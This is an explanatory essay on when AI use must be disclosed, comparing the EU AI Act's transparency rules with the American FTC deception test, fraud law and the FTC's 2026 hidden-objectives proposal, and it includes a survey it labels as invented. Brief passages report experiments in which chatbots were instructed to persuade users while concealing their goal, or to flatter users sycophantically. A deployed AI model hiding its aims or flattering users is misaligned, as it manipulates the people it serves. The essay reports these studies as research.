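# What people assume about human involvement, and when AI use must be disclosed

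## Who did the work, and what a disclosure can say

AI disclosure means telling people that an AI system had a part in something they receive, such as a reply from a shop, a letter from an insurer or an article in a newspaper. Firms, clinics and publishers now use language models (programs that produce fluent text on request) for work that employees used to do, and the recipient often cannot tell. Many people assume, sometimes correctly, that a person wrote the message, checked it or made the decision.

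Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, sets transparency rules for AI. Among other things, it requires companies that make chatbots to design them so that users learn they are dealing with AI. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed official attempt so far to work out who must disclose what to whom.

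### Four ways of dividing the work

AI involvement, in the broad sense, is any part an AI system plays in what a person receives, from drafting a sentence to making the decision. Because the term covers cases with little in common, it helps to ask what the AI did and what people did.

In the simplest arrangement, AI deals with the person directly. In a shop's helpdesk chat, for example, a customer types that a parcel has not come, and the system looks up the order and replies without any employee seeing the exchange. Article 50 makes an exception to disclosure where it is obvious that one is dealing with AI (the obviousness exception). The test is what would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", whom EU consumer law calls the average consumer. The European Commission limits the exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. It lists helpdesk chats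 among those that do not qualify, because customers may mistake the replies for a person's, even if they know that chatbots exist.

In other cases, AI drafts a message and a person sends it, as in clinics where software drafts answers to patients' questions and a doctor sends them under his own name, with or without changes. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a study that linked a drafting tool to quicker replies but not to less after-hours work for clinicians. According to Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, doctors spent the most time per message editing those about clinical interpretation, but the most time in total on scheduling messages, because they edited those so often. The patient sees the doctor's name in every case, and edit records can't show whether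 a doctor who sent a draft unchanged read it carefully or never read it.

AI can also sort cases or recommend decisions that a person then signs. An insurer's software compares a claim with the company's criteria and marks it for refusal, and a doctor on the insurer's staff signs the letter. Here the AI contributes a judgement, whereas in the clinic it contributed wording. The doctor may have spent half an hour on the file or only clicked once, and that difference is central to lawsuits against American health insurers.

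In the last case, a person does the work alone and AI adds nothing of substance. A reader may still assume this from a signature at the foot of a letter.

An AI-written news summary can fall under different arrangements depending on whether an editor checks it. Suppose a newspaper's website puts a few AI-written sentences above a reporter's article on a town council decision. If an editor checks them against the article, AI has drafted and a person has published. If nobody does, readers get the system's text directly. The European Commission uses nearly this example and says the newspaper must label the summary unless someone has exercised real editorial control over it and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it.

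Whether the clinic must give notice also depends on what people did. The Commission says Article 50's chatbot rule does not cover an employee who uses AI to help answer customers, or AI replies that people have "properly reviewed and sent". But a firm cannot escape the rule merely because an employee could have stepped in. Article 50's separate rule for text that informs the public does not cover a letter to one patient, which is private correspondence. So a clinic whose doctor reads the draft owes the patient no notice under Article 50. If the doctor sends it unread, the clinic's case for not giving notice looks much weaker, but the patient has no way of finding out that it wasn't read.

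### Four things a disclosure can tell people

Identity disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and not a person. It suits the helpdesk chat. The Commission wants it to be specific, so a general line such as "Services on this website use AI" is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" alone. Identity disclosure makes no sense in the clinic's message, because the patient is dealing with a doctor, even though the doctor had help from AI.

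Authorship disclosure means telling people that AI wrote, or helped to write, what they are reading, as in a label on a news summary or a line at the foot of a doctor's message. These disclosures can be vague, since "written with the help of AI" is true whether the AI corrected a comma or wrote a whole explanation of a blood test. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 researchers how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks. They varied how much the human author did, from doing most of the work and checking the AI's output closely to leaving most of the work to the AI and checking loosely. Respondents thought disclosure more necessary when the human did less, and they expected authors to declare who takes responsibility for the result. Mohapatra and Pruthi then analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences.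 Although the authors were writing for experts and were required to disclose AI use, 98% of statements at one conference and 77% at the other did not declare who was responsible. Authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, which respondents thought less in need of disclosure. The survey is small and covers only computer science.

Review disclosure means telling people whether a person checked the output or decision, and how. Human review here means that a person with relevant knowledge examines the substance of an AI output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The European Commission asks for much the same before a publisher may drop the AI label from a text. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and a spell-check, an automated check or a cursory approval does not count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the publisher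 loses this exception to labeling.

The insurer's refusal shows why human review needs a disclosure of its own. A policyholder who reads "AI was used in handling your claim" does not learn whether a doctor read the file. Another provision of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, but this too reveals only that AI took part. "A doctor reviewed your claim" may be a half-truth, a true statement that misleads by what it leaves out, if the doctor spent only seconds on the file. The EU's rule for news exempts publishers from the label if they carry out a review, but never requires them to announce it. A reader who sees no label therefore cannot tell whether a summary was written by a reporter, written by AI and checked by an editor, or wrongly left unlabelled.

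Intent disclosure means telling people what the AI system has been instructed to achieve, and for whom. An experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested it separately from identity disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the same label together with the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. On a 100-point scale, attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the policy with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. At least 98% of each group knew that they had talked to AI, so the label added almost nothing to what they knew. Because the instructions disclosed three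 pieces of information together, the experiment cannot show which of them reduced the bot's influence.

Warning people how a system tends to behave differs from disclosing its instructions. In the experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to treat whatever users had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." Others saw one warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The warning described the chatbot's agreement as a tendency, although the researchers had ordered it. That may partly explain why the warning did so little, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

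In each of the four standing examples a firm can give a true notice and leave the more pressing question open.

| Example | A true notice | What the person still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk chat | "You are chatting with an AI system" | Whether the shop has instructed it to offer store credit before a refund |
| Clinic message | "Written with the help of AI" | Whether the doctor read it before sending it |
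| Insurer's refusal | "We use AI in handling claims" | Whether the doctor opened the file |
| News summary | "AI-generated summary" | Whether an editor compared it with the article |

### People doing the work of a supposed AI

Customers or investors can also make the opposite mistake and credit AI with work that people did by hand. The shopping app Nate is a well-documented case, though the documents so far are mostly accusations. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the office alleges that he told investors the app could complete purchases on any shopping site "without human intervention", apart from a few edge cases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds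 of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the orders by hand. The indictment also alleges that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that showed it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, brought a parallel civil case. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC says Saniger raised over $42 million and asks the court to bar him from serving as a company officer or director. He pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. The firm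 describes the case as the first over AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement. Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, settled a case in which the SEC alleged that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

The charges against Saniger rest on false statements to investors, which makes them easier to bring than a complaint about a failure to disclose. But if the allegations are true, a shopper who thought software was entering her billing details was presumably giving them to a stranger in a call centre, and she might well have wanted a notice that people were involved.

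### Three views, and where they part

On one view, a firm need not disclose its tools unless its silence would mislead people by leaving out a fact they needed (deception by omission). American law asks whether the omission would mislead a "reasonable consumer" and whether the fact was material, meaning likely to affect that person's choice or conduct. On this view, the clinic wrongs its patient only if she takes the doctor's name to mean that he wrote or read the message, and if that would matter to her.

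Others hold that people are entitled to be told about AI use, even if the omission did not mislead them. The European Commission defends Article 50 partly on practical grounds, such as helping people judge how far to trust a reply, but it also appeals to autonomy and human dignity. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 72% called it extremely or very important that a health care provider tell them when AI is used, according to Becker's Physician Leadership, in *Patients want a say over AI in their care*.

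Others think human review matters more than the notice. In their view, a policyholder whose claim was wrongly refused needs a doctor who reads the file and can overturn the software's decision, and a sentence about AI at the foot of the letter does not help her. The Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* also supports this view, finding that Americans are generally open to AI in medical tasks but largely do not want it operating without human oversight.

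These views differ on what people assume. If customers already assume that a helpdesk chat is AI, not disclosing this misleads few of them, and the case for a notice has to rest on their entitlement to be told. In the Pew survey, 16% of adults said their providers had used AI in their care, 37% thought this had never happened and 46% did not know. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, compares these figures with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their practices. That 81% includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practices had adopted, and a practice may use AI without using it in a given patient's care. Even so, some of the 37% are probably wrong.

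The two arguments for disclosure also differ in whether they depend on a notice changing what people do. If a notice leaves people's choices and beliefs unchanged, that weakens the argument that disclosure protects them, but not the argument that they have a right to know.

Trust or ratings may also fall when someone discloses that they used AI, a drop known as the trust penalty. If silent firms escape this penalty, a disclosure duty that regulators cannot enforce would put honest firms at a disadvantage. Someone who believes people are entitled to know about AI use may accept that result, but it matters a great deal to anyone who would require disclosure only when silence misleads.

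A disclosure may also affect who bears the loss when AI gets something wrong. Suppose the shop's chat warns that AI can make mistakes, and a customer loses money by relying on a false answer about refunds. The shop may argue that she took the risk. Moving legal responsibility from the firm to the person who was told about the AI is called a liability shift. It most worries people who put human review first, because a firm could then protect itself with one sentence and avoid paying for the review.

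## Silence is wrong only when it misleads

Firms keep quiet about most of what goes into their work. A restaurant doesn't name the company that froze its peas, and a solicitor doesn't mention that a trainee drafted a letter. People who think existing law is enough want to treat AI the same way. In their view, a firm does nothing wrong by not mentioning AI if customers form no false belief, or form one that makes no difference to them.

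Bilal Sayyed takes this position on hidden objectives in AI systems. He directed policy planning from 2018 to 2021 at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices deceptive business practices. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) says the FTC's existing policies "already supply the necessary legal framework" and can cover any genuine consumer-protection problem of this kind. The same argument could be made about undisclosed AI authorship. Deception law applies to every technology, so nobody has to define AI or decide how much help from software counts as use. It also requires a regulator to find out what people believe before ordering a firm to disclose something.

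### The FTC's three-part test

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices without defining either word. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress known as the Policy Statement on Deception. Two commissioners dissented, but the agency still uses the test. The FTC (2016) restated it when addressing advertisements designed to look like something else, such as news articles. Those cases resemble the clinic's because the reader may be wrong about who is speaking even if every sentence is accurate.

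The FTC's test begins with a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, so the agency does not have to find a customer who was fooled. It looks at the impression the whole transaction leaves, and a true statement in small print may not correct a false headline.

The FTC then asks how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the practice. A firm is not liable for every foolish misreading. The 1983 statement repeats an example from an older case: a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker may still sell it under that name. A reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it, and a practice that misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is deceptive if it is material. If a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. If a firm addresses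 a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would respond. For the clinic, that means patients, some of them ill and worried, rather than people who follow news about software.

Finally, the misleading point has to be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people do, though not necessarily what they buy. One of the FTC's examples is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which affected what owners did after they had bought the car. The FTC also doesn't ask whether people have good reason to prefer one product to another. A patient who prefers a clumsy sentence from her doctor to a polished one from a program doesn't have to justify that preference.

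The FTC presumes that some information is material, including express claims, matters of health and safety, and facts the seller knew an ordinary consumer would need. A firm can offer evidence to rebut this presumption. Where the presumption doesn't apply, the agency may need proof that a fact is material, such as a higher price for products with the feature, a reliable survey or credible testimony. It promises "special caution" with implied claims.

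### Pure omissions, half-truths and proof

Under the 1983 statement, "[n]ot all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." It cites a case in which the FTC refused to require nutrition information in every advertisement. Whether an advertisement needed it would depend on the nutritional claims it made.

Much depends on whether the firm has said anything that its silence makes misleading. If a shop's chat window has no name on it and nothing else that suggests a person, the shop has made a pure omission, and a customer who assumed a person was replying would have to show that the setting made this assumption reasonable. If the window shows the name Emma, a photograph and the words "Emma is typing", each element may be defensible on its own (a firm can name its software what it likes), but together they are a half-truth, which misleads because it leaves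 out that Emma is a program.

The setting can also imply a claim. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so keeping quiet about a defect that makes it unfit is deceptive even if the seller never mentioned quality. In a case against the car dealer Peacock Buick, the FTC found that buyers of nearly new used cars priced close to list price would assume that no earlier use had seriously reduced the cars' value. The dealer had to correct that assumption even though it had never made the claim itself.

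According to Sayyed's summary of the case law, the FTC may rely on its own reading of an advertisement to find an implied claim only where the claim is reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement. Otherwise, on the same summary, it needs outside evidence, such as surveys, consumer testimony or tests in which people read the advertisement and report what they understood it to mean. For omissions, the 1983 statement says that the agency can sometimes presume a false belief and at other times may need evidence of what consumers expect.

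The Alaskan crafts case is the closest older parallel to undisclosed AI writing. A company called Leonard Porter sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and FTC staff argued that buyers wrongly thought Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because staff had not shown that buyers believed this, and the commissioners would not infer it from looking at the goods. They said some testimony was needed to support the claim, though not elaborate proof. Unsigned AI text is in much the same position. Many readers may assume that a person wrote it, but a regulator who wants to act on that assumption has to show that readers hold it.

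The 1983 statement gives no percentage for a "significant minority". In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15% of buyers, or even 10%. Judges have not turned that remark into a fixed threshold, and they also consider how serious the subject is. Still, the remark means that a firm cannot defend itself by showing that most customers guessed correctly.

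The principle that silence is wrong only when it misleads is a little narrower than the American statute its defenders rely on. A footnote to the 1983 statement says that an omission that deceives nobody may still be illegal if it is unfair. The FTC used this reasoning to make sellers of home insulation disclose a standard measure of performance, because buyers had no common way to compare products and could not reasonably avoid choosing badly. Unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. A patient who has no way to learn that nobody read her message might easily show that she couldn't avoid the injury, but she might struggle to show that it was substantial unless the message was wrong and she came to harm.

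### Applying the test to the clinic

The clinic puts a doctor's name at the foot of the message without saying that he wrote it, so the dispute is about what the name conveys. The more natural reading is that the doctor has read the message and stands by it. The stronger reading, that he wrote it himself, is open to doubt because people know that executives sign letters their assistants draft, and doctors have long used templates.

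If the doctor read the draft and corrected it where necessary, the natural reading of his signature is true. Not mentioning the AI is deceptive only if a significant minority of patients reasonably take the signature to mean that he chose the words, and if that belief affects what they do. It might for some messages. For example, a patient who receives a gentle note about a frightening result may decide to stay with this doctor because the note seems kind.

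If the doctor sent the draft unread, the message implies something false, and the FTC might well be able to show this without a survey, since a signature strongly implies that the signer has read the letter. Whether that implication is material depends on the message. A patient who is told "Your result is normal and you don't need to come in" will stay at home because of it, so it matters whether a doctor read it. "We have moved your appointment to Tuesday" is equally useful whoever read it, provided the appointment is on Tuesday. A clinic that wanted to satisfy the test with the least effort would make sure that doctors read the clinical messages, and would worry much less about scheduling.

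The application also exposes two practical weaknesses. First, Section 5 mainly covers for-profit businesses, which leaves out a large share of American hospitals, and patients cannot sue under it themselves, so they would need a state consumer law or the common law. Second, an unread draft leaves a trace only in the clinic's own records, so nobody outside would normally know there was anything to investigate.

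Patients' beliefs can also change. In the Pew survey, 37% thought their providers never use AI. If that share falls, silence about AI drafting will mislead fewer people, and a clinic's silence may become lawful even though the clinic has changed nothing. Defenders of the test accept this because they think a notice exists to correct a mistaken belief and can be dropped once people no longer hold it.

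### An invented survey

Suppose a regulator suspects that a clinic sends patients AI-drafted messages that no one there has read, and wants to know how patients interpret them. The survey below and all its numbers are invented.

Researchers recruit 800 adults who have messaged a doctor in the past year and randomly assign them to two groups of 400. Everyone reads the same reply, signed by a Dr Lowe, which explains that a cholesterol result is slightly high and that no appointment is necessary. The test group sees the reply as the clinic sends it. The control group sees it with the line "AI wrote this message and no doctor has read it" at the top. The researchers first ask an open question about how the message came to be written, to avoid suggesting an answer. Then they ask whether a doctor read it before it was sent, and they ask those who say yes what they would have done if they had known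 that no doctor had.

| Invented results | Test group (no notice) | Control group (notice) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe a doctor read the message | 248 of 400 (62%) | 104 of 400 (26%) | 36 points |
| Believe it, and would have acted differently if they had known otherwise | 124 of 400 (31%) | 52 of 400 (13%) | 18 points |

The 62% on its own overstates the problem. In the control group 26% say a doctor read the message although a line at the top says the opposite. Those people skimmed, guessed or took the notice for boilerplate, and a similar number in the test group would presumably have done the same. Subtracting them leaves the share whose false belief comes from the clinic's silence:

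62% − 26% = 36 percentage points.

Only some of these people would have acted differently, for example by ringing the clinic or asking for an appointment. Counting only them gives 31% − 13% = 18 points. The margin of error for groups of this size is about six points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 12. That is still above the lower of the two figures in the Firestone case, though the clinic's lawyers could dispute whether it is enough.

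The clinic would also dispute the control, the version of the reply with a notice at the top. Comparing against it measures the effect of silence as a whole, but the clinic might say that it is responsible only for what it put in the message. If another group of 400 saw the reply signed "Riverside Clinic", with no doctor's name, and 48% of them believed a doctor had read it, then the doctor's name would account for 14 of the 36 points and people's general expectations of clinics for the other 22. The 1983 statement covers omissions that leave a "reasonable expectation or belief" misleading, which is a reason to count all 36. The Alaskan case shows why the clinic would resist that, since any false belief there also came from assumptions the buyers already held.

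All of this applies only if Dr Lowe did not read the draft. If he did, the 62% are right, and the survey is no evidence that the clinic misled anyone about whether he read it. The researchers would then have to ask who wrote the words and whether that mattered to the patients.

### The duty to speak in private lawsuits

Someone who loses money because another person stayed silent usually relies on the common law of fraud, which American judges have built up case by case. Many courts follow the standard summary of that law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, compiled by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. Under Section 551, a party to a business transaction is not liable for saying nothing unless it had a duty to speak. The section lists the situations that create this duty, and three of them bear on AI.

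A duty to disclose can arise from a relation of trust and confidence, which courts commonly find between doctor and patient. A party who has made a partial or ambiguous statement must also add what he knows is necessary to stop it misleading. Finally, a party must disclose a fact "basic to the transaction" if he knows that the other is about to deal under a mistake about it, and if the other would reasonably expect disclosure because of their relationship, the customs of the trade or other objective circumstances.

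A fact can be material to a transaction without being basic to it. The Restatement illustrates this with house sales. A seller who knows that the house is riddled with termites must say so, because the buyer is paying partly for a sound building. But the seller need not correct a buyer who wrongly expects a new highway nearby to raise the value, even though the highway may be the reason he is buying. The fact that no medically trained person formed a medical opinion seems basic, like the termites, while AI help with phrasing an opinion that a doctor did form seems closer to the highway.

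Section 551 is awkward to apply to a new technology because it refers to the customs of the trade. If no clinic mentions AI drafting, a patient will find it harder to show that she reasonably expected to be told about it, so a whole trade can weaken the duty by keeping quiet. The relation of trust does not depend on custom in this way, so a patient has a better claim than a shopper. Both still have to show that they relied on the silence and suffered a loss.

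### The European rule on misleading omissions

Under the European Union's general rule, Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), a commercial practice is misleading if it omits material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed transactional decision, and if the omission causes or is likely to cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, giving it too late or wording it unclearly counts as an omission, as does failing to reveal a practice's commercial purpose when it is not already apparent.

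Article 7 puts less weight on false belief than the FTC's test does. The FTC looks at whether people came away with a wrong impression, while Article 7 looks at whether they lacked information they needed. A customer with no belief about whether AI handled her complaint has no false belief to correct, so American law would probably not help her. Under the directive she could still argue that she needed to know. She would have to show that knowing would probably have changed a "transactional decision", which the Court of Justice reads broadly enough to include the decision to enter a shop. The European rule therefore also stops short of a general right to be told.

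The directive also handles proof differently. Its preamble says the average consumer test is not a statistical one, and that national judges should use their own judgement to decide how such a consumer would typically react. A judge who finds this hard may order an opinion poll but doesn't have to, so the court may never need to decide whether 12% or 18% is enough.

Whether Article 7 applies to a clinic depends partly on who pays. At a private practice, deciding not to book a consultation is a purchasing decision, and a reassuring message that no doctor read could plainly influence it. Article 7 fits poorly with a public health service that doesn't charge patients. Article 7 also automatically treats information as material if EU law requires it in commercial communication. A firm that breaks its notice duty under Article 50 of the AI Act in a sales chat may therefore also commit a misleading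 omission, though the AI Act is recent and courts have yet to work out how the two laws fit together.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on hidden objectives

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed applying its deception test to the aims that developers build into AI systems, which users can't see. According to the announcement (FTC, 2026), companies that distort outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives could be deceiving consumers. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal. The initiative came from the White House, which in a December 2025 executive order told the agency to explain how Section 5 bears on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The announcement singles out Colorado's AI law.

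The FTC argues in its proposal that AI companies have told the public, expressly and by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and budgets allow. Users therefore expect answers that aren't skewed by a hidden objective. A company that steers outputs away from what users asked for or reasonably expect is likely to deceive them unless it adequately discloses this, whatever its motive. According to law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), wrong answers caused by real technical limits do not break the law on their own, and the agency has no issue with companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

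The proposal's main empirical support is that consumers accept AI outputs without fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed traces this figure to a footnote citing a Forbes article of 5 March 2026, whose headline credits Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with finding that 91% of users do not fact-check AI. The article's likely source is Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, which recorded whether certain behaviours appeared in anonymised conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* puts the sample at nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude from January 2026. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to verify facts in conversations where Claude produced a finished item such as a document or code.

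If that is the origin, the figure's meaning changed before it reached the FTC. Anthropic counted conversations, the headline refers to users, and the proposal refers to occasions on which people accept an output. A transcript shows whether a user challenged an answer in the chat, but not whether she looked it up elsewhere afterwards, and many requests, such as one for a birthday poem, contain nothing to check. The sample also covers only one company's product. The figure is decent evidence that people seldom question Claude inside the conversation, but weak evidence about consumers and AI in general.

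Sayyed agrees with the FTC that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant, and that undisclosed design choices can deceive. His main objection is that the agency assumed, without establishing, that the companies had made a representation. The proposal takes marketing lines from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", and infers from them a single promise that binds the whole industry. Sayyed regards much of this marketing as puffery, the vague boasting that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. If the FTC thinks people hear a specific promise in it, he wants evidence for each company.

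Sayyed similarly argues that the 90% figure may show that people rely on AI outputs, but not what they expect of the company's training objectives. Someone who accepts answers unchecked may well assume that the system balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone. According to the proposal itself, systems often pursue several objectives at once and consumers often expect this. Sayyed also asks why an undisclosed equity objective should need a notice when an undisclosed safety refusal, which frustrates the user just as much, does not.

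Other critics go further. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Techdirt complains that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. In *Public Comment re*, the Cato Institute accuses the agency of appointing itself an arbiter of truth.

Sayyed is right about the industry-wide promise. He can't insist on a survey every time, because the 1983 statement says the agency will not generally require outside evidence. But that rule covers claims whose meaning is plain from the advertisement, and a slogan about a thinking partner does not plainly convey anything about training objectives. His objection would be much weaker in the case of a single company that advertised neutral answers and secretly trained its model to favour one side.

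The proposal has no legal force. At the end of August 2026, a month after comments had closed, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposed statement with no effective date. No final version appears to have followed, and even a final version would not bind anyone directly. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a note from another law firm, BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency gives.

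The proposal is about intent disclosure, meaning disclosure of what a system aims at, so it applies to human involvement mostly by analogy. Its theory would not require a firm to reveal that AI wrote a message or to have a person check one, and its exception for technical errors means that leaving mistakes uncorrected is not deceptive in itself. The 90% figure doesn't help either, because people chatting with Claude know that they are using AI, so their habits are not evidence of what a patient assumes when she gets a message signed with her doctor's name.

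The analogy still favours the patient. If the FTC believes that slogans can imply a promise about how a model was trained, it can hardly deny that a doctor's signature implies one about who read the message. Sayyed's demand for evidence is also far easier to meet in the patient's case, because the regulator can test one specific message by asking patients what they take the signature to mean.

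## People are entitled to be told

FTC staff lost the Alaskan crafts case because they could not show what buyers believed. Anyone who uses deception law against a firm that doesn't disclose its AI use must also show what customers believe, and may have to do it again when those beliefs change. People who think there is a right to be told would remove this requirement. They think a customer who is talking to a program should be told at the start, even if she has already guessed or knowing would not change what she does.

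### Why supporters want a right

EU lawmakers gave their reasons in the AI Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles. In recital 132 they cite the risks of impersonation and deception, which they say exist whether or not the Act classes a system as high-risk. In recital 133 they add that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from genuine content. Recital 134 covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and text that informs the public.

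The European Commission draws several arguments from these recitals, including that people who know what they are dealing with make better decisions and can calibrate their trust, or rely on a source as much as it deserves. Suppose a shop's chat promises a customer a cash refund. If she thinks an employee wrote the message, she may assume that he knows the policy and that his manager will honour the promise. If she knows a program wrote it, she may ask for confirmation by email. Calibration can also raise trust, since she might reasonably believe a program over a tired employee about where her parcel is.

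The Commission also lists human dignity, but doesn't explain how failing to disclose AI use violates it. One possible argument uses the example of a widow who reports her husband's death through an insurer's chat. She apologises for rambling and thanks "Emma", the chatbot, for being patient. She would have behaved differently towards a machine, so the firm has accepted candour and courtesy that she didn't agree to give one. On this argument, the firm wrongs her even if every answer was correct and she lost nothing. The FTC's test would protect her from her false belief only if it was material, and a regulator would have to treat talking more freely as conduct that matters. The dignity argument is strong for identity disclosure but much weaker for authorship disclosure, because people don't confide in a news summary.

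I think the best argument for the right is that a general duty to disclose is easier to enforce than deception law. Deception law depends on somebody noticing the deception, and a customer who still believes Emma is a person never complains. With a duty to disclose, an inspector can open the chat window and look for the notice.

### Whom Article 50(1) binds

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the chatbot rule, applies to the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If a shop rents its helpdesk software from a vendor and uses it as supplied, the vendor is the provider and must build in the notice. The shop is only a "deployer" and has no duty under Article 50(1). If the shop builds its own chatbot, or retrains the vendor's model and launches the result under its own brand, it becomes a provider too.

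The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, and it covers open-source systems. Chatbots already on the market had to comply from 2 August 2026, with no grace period. The Commission exempts systems used only for scientific research, so researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one do not have to tell participants which is which.

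A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. Unlike the plaintiff in an American fraud suit, a complainant doesn't have to show that she believed anything false, relied on it or lost money. However, the Act itself doesn't give her a claim to damages.

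The system must also be "intended to interact directly with natural persons", which the Commission reads as four requirements. It must be an AI system, which excludes ordinary out-of-office emails and replies that follow fixed rules. It must interact, meaning that information or actions pass in both directions and the system responds to what the person does. One question and one answer are enough, and the system may start the exchange. The interaction must be direct, so the rule doesn't cover an employee who sends a reply that AI helped to draft. The other party must be a human being, so the rule doesn't cover two programs exchanging data in the background.

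This leaves out much everyday AI. The Commission's list of excluded systems includes spam filters, recommendation systems, translation and transcription tools, and software that completes a sentence as someone types. It also includes decision-support systems that show people output but don't let them interact. An insurer's claim-sorting software appears to fit that description. If so, Article 50(1) doesn't entitle a policyholder whose claim is refused to be told about the software, because it only gives people a right to know when they are interacting with an AI.

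### When AI is too obvious to mention

The obviousness exception depends on what the average consumer would recognise, and the Commission defines that consumer in two steps. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including foreseeable users it did not target. It then asks how informed and observant an average member of that audience would be. This standard is higher for an audience of specialists and lower for one that includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities.

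Only after this does the provider ask whether the AI would be obvious to such a person. Visible mechanical parts or a robotic voice make it more obvious, and a human profile picture or natural-sounding speech makes it less so. Several of the Commission's examples fall close to the line:

| No notice needed | Notice needed |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant open only to professional developers | A chatbot on a public platform or helpdesk |
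| An in-house assistant for trained staff who know it is AI | A lifelike avatar in virtual reality |
| A computer-controlled character in a single-player game | A robot pet that closely resembles a real animal |
| AI built into a home appliance that only helps to run it | |

In the examples on the left, the setting rules out a human. Nobody else can join a single-player game, so there is no other player that even a child could mistake the character for. In the examples on the right, a person or a real animal could plausibly be there.

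The Commission gives two main reasons for accepting the exception only where "almost no doubt" remains. The exception takes away a right, so it has to be read narrowly, and AI is becoming harder to recognise as the systems write and speak more like people. Leaving out a needed notice also does more harm than adding an unnecessary line of text, because somebody may confide in a program she takes for a person.

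But the Commission may have gone further than the Act allows. It says a provider can't rely on the exception if the public, including vulnerable people to whom the AI is less obvious, can use the system. Almost every consumer product fits that description. The Act refers to one reasonably well-informed person, and requires providers to take account of vulnerable groups when they carry out the duty. A provider could argue that the Commission has replaced the average user with the most easily confused one. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* expects lawyers to fight over "obviousness", and they seem likely to start here. Until the Court of Justice rules, a provider that leaves the notice out takes a risk.

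The exception also reverses the burden of proof. In the United States a regulator has to show that a significant minority of reasonable people are misled, whereas in the EU the provider has to show that the AI is obvious. If 7% of customers took a plain chat window, with no name or photograph, for a person, an FTC lawyer would struggle to meet the US standard, since 7% is below even the lower figure in the Firestone case. The provider would also struggle in the EU if the 7% included many elderly customers, because it could hardly claim that the window left almost no doubt. The same customers could therefore be entitled to a notice in France but not in Ohio.

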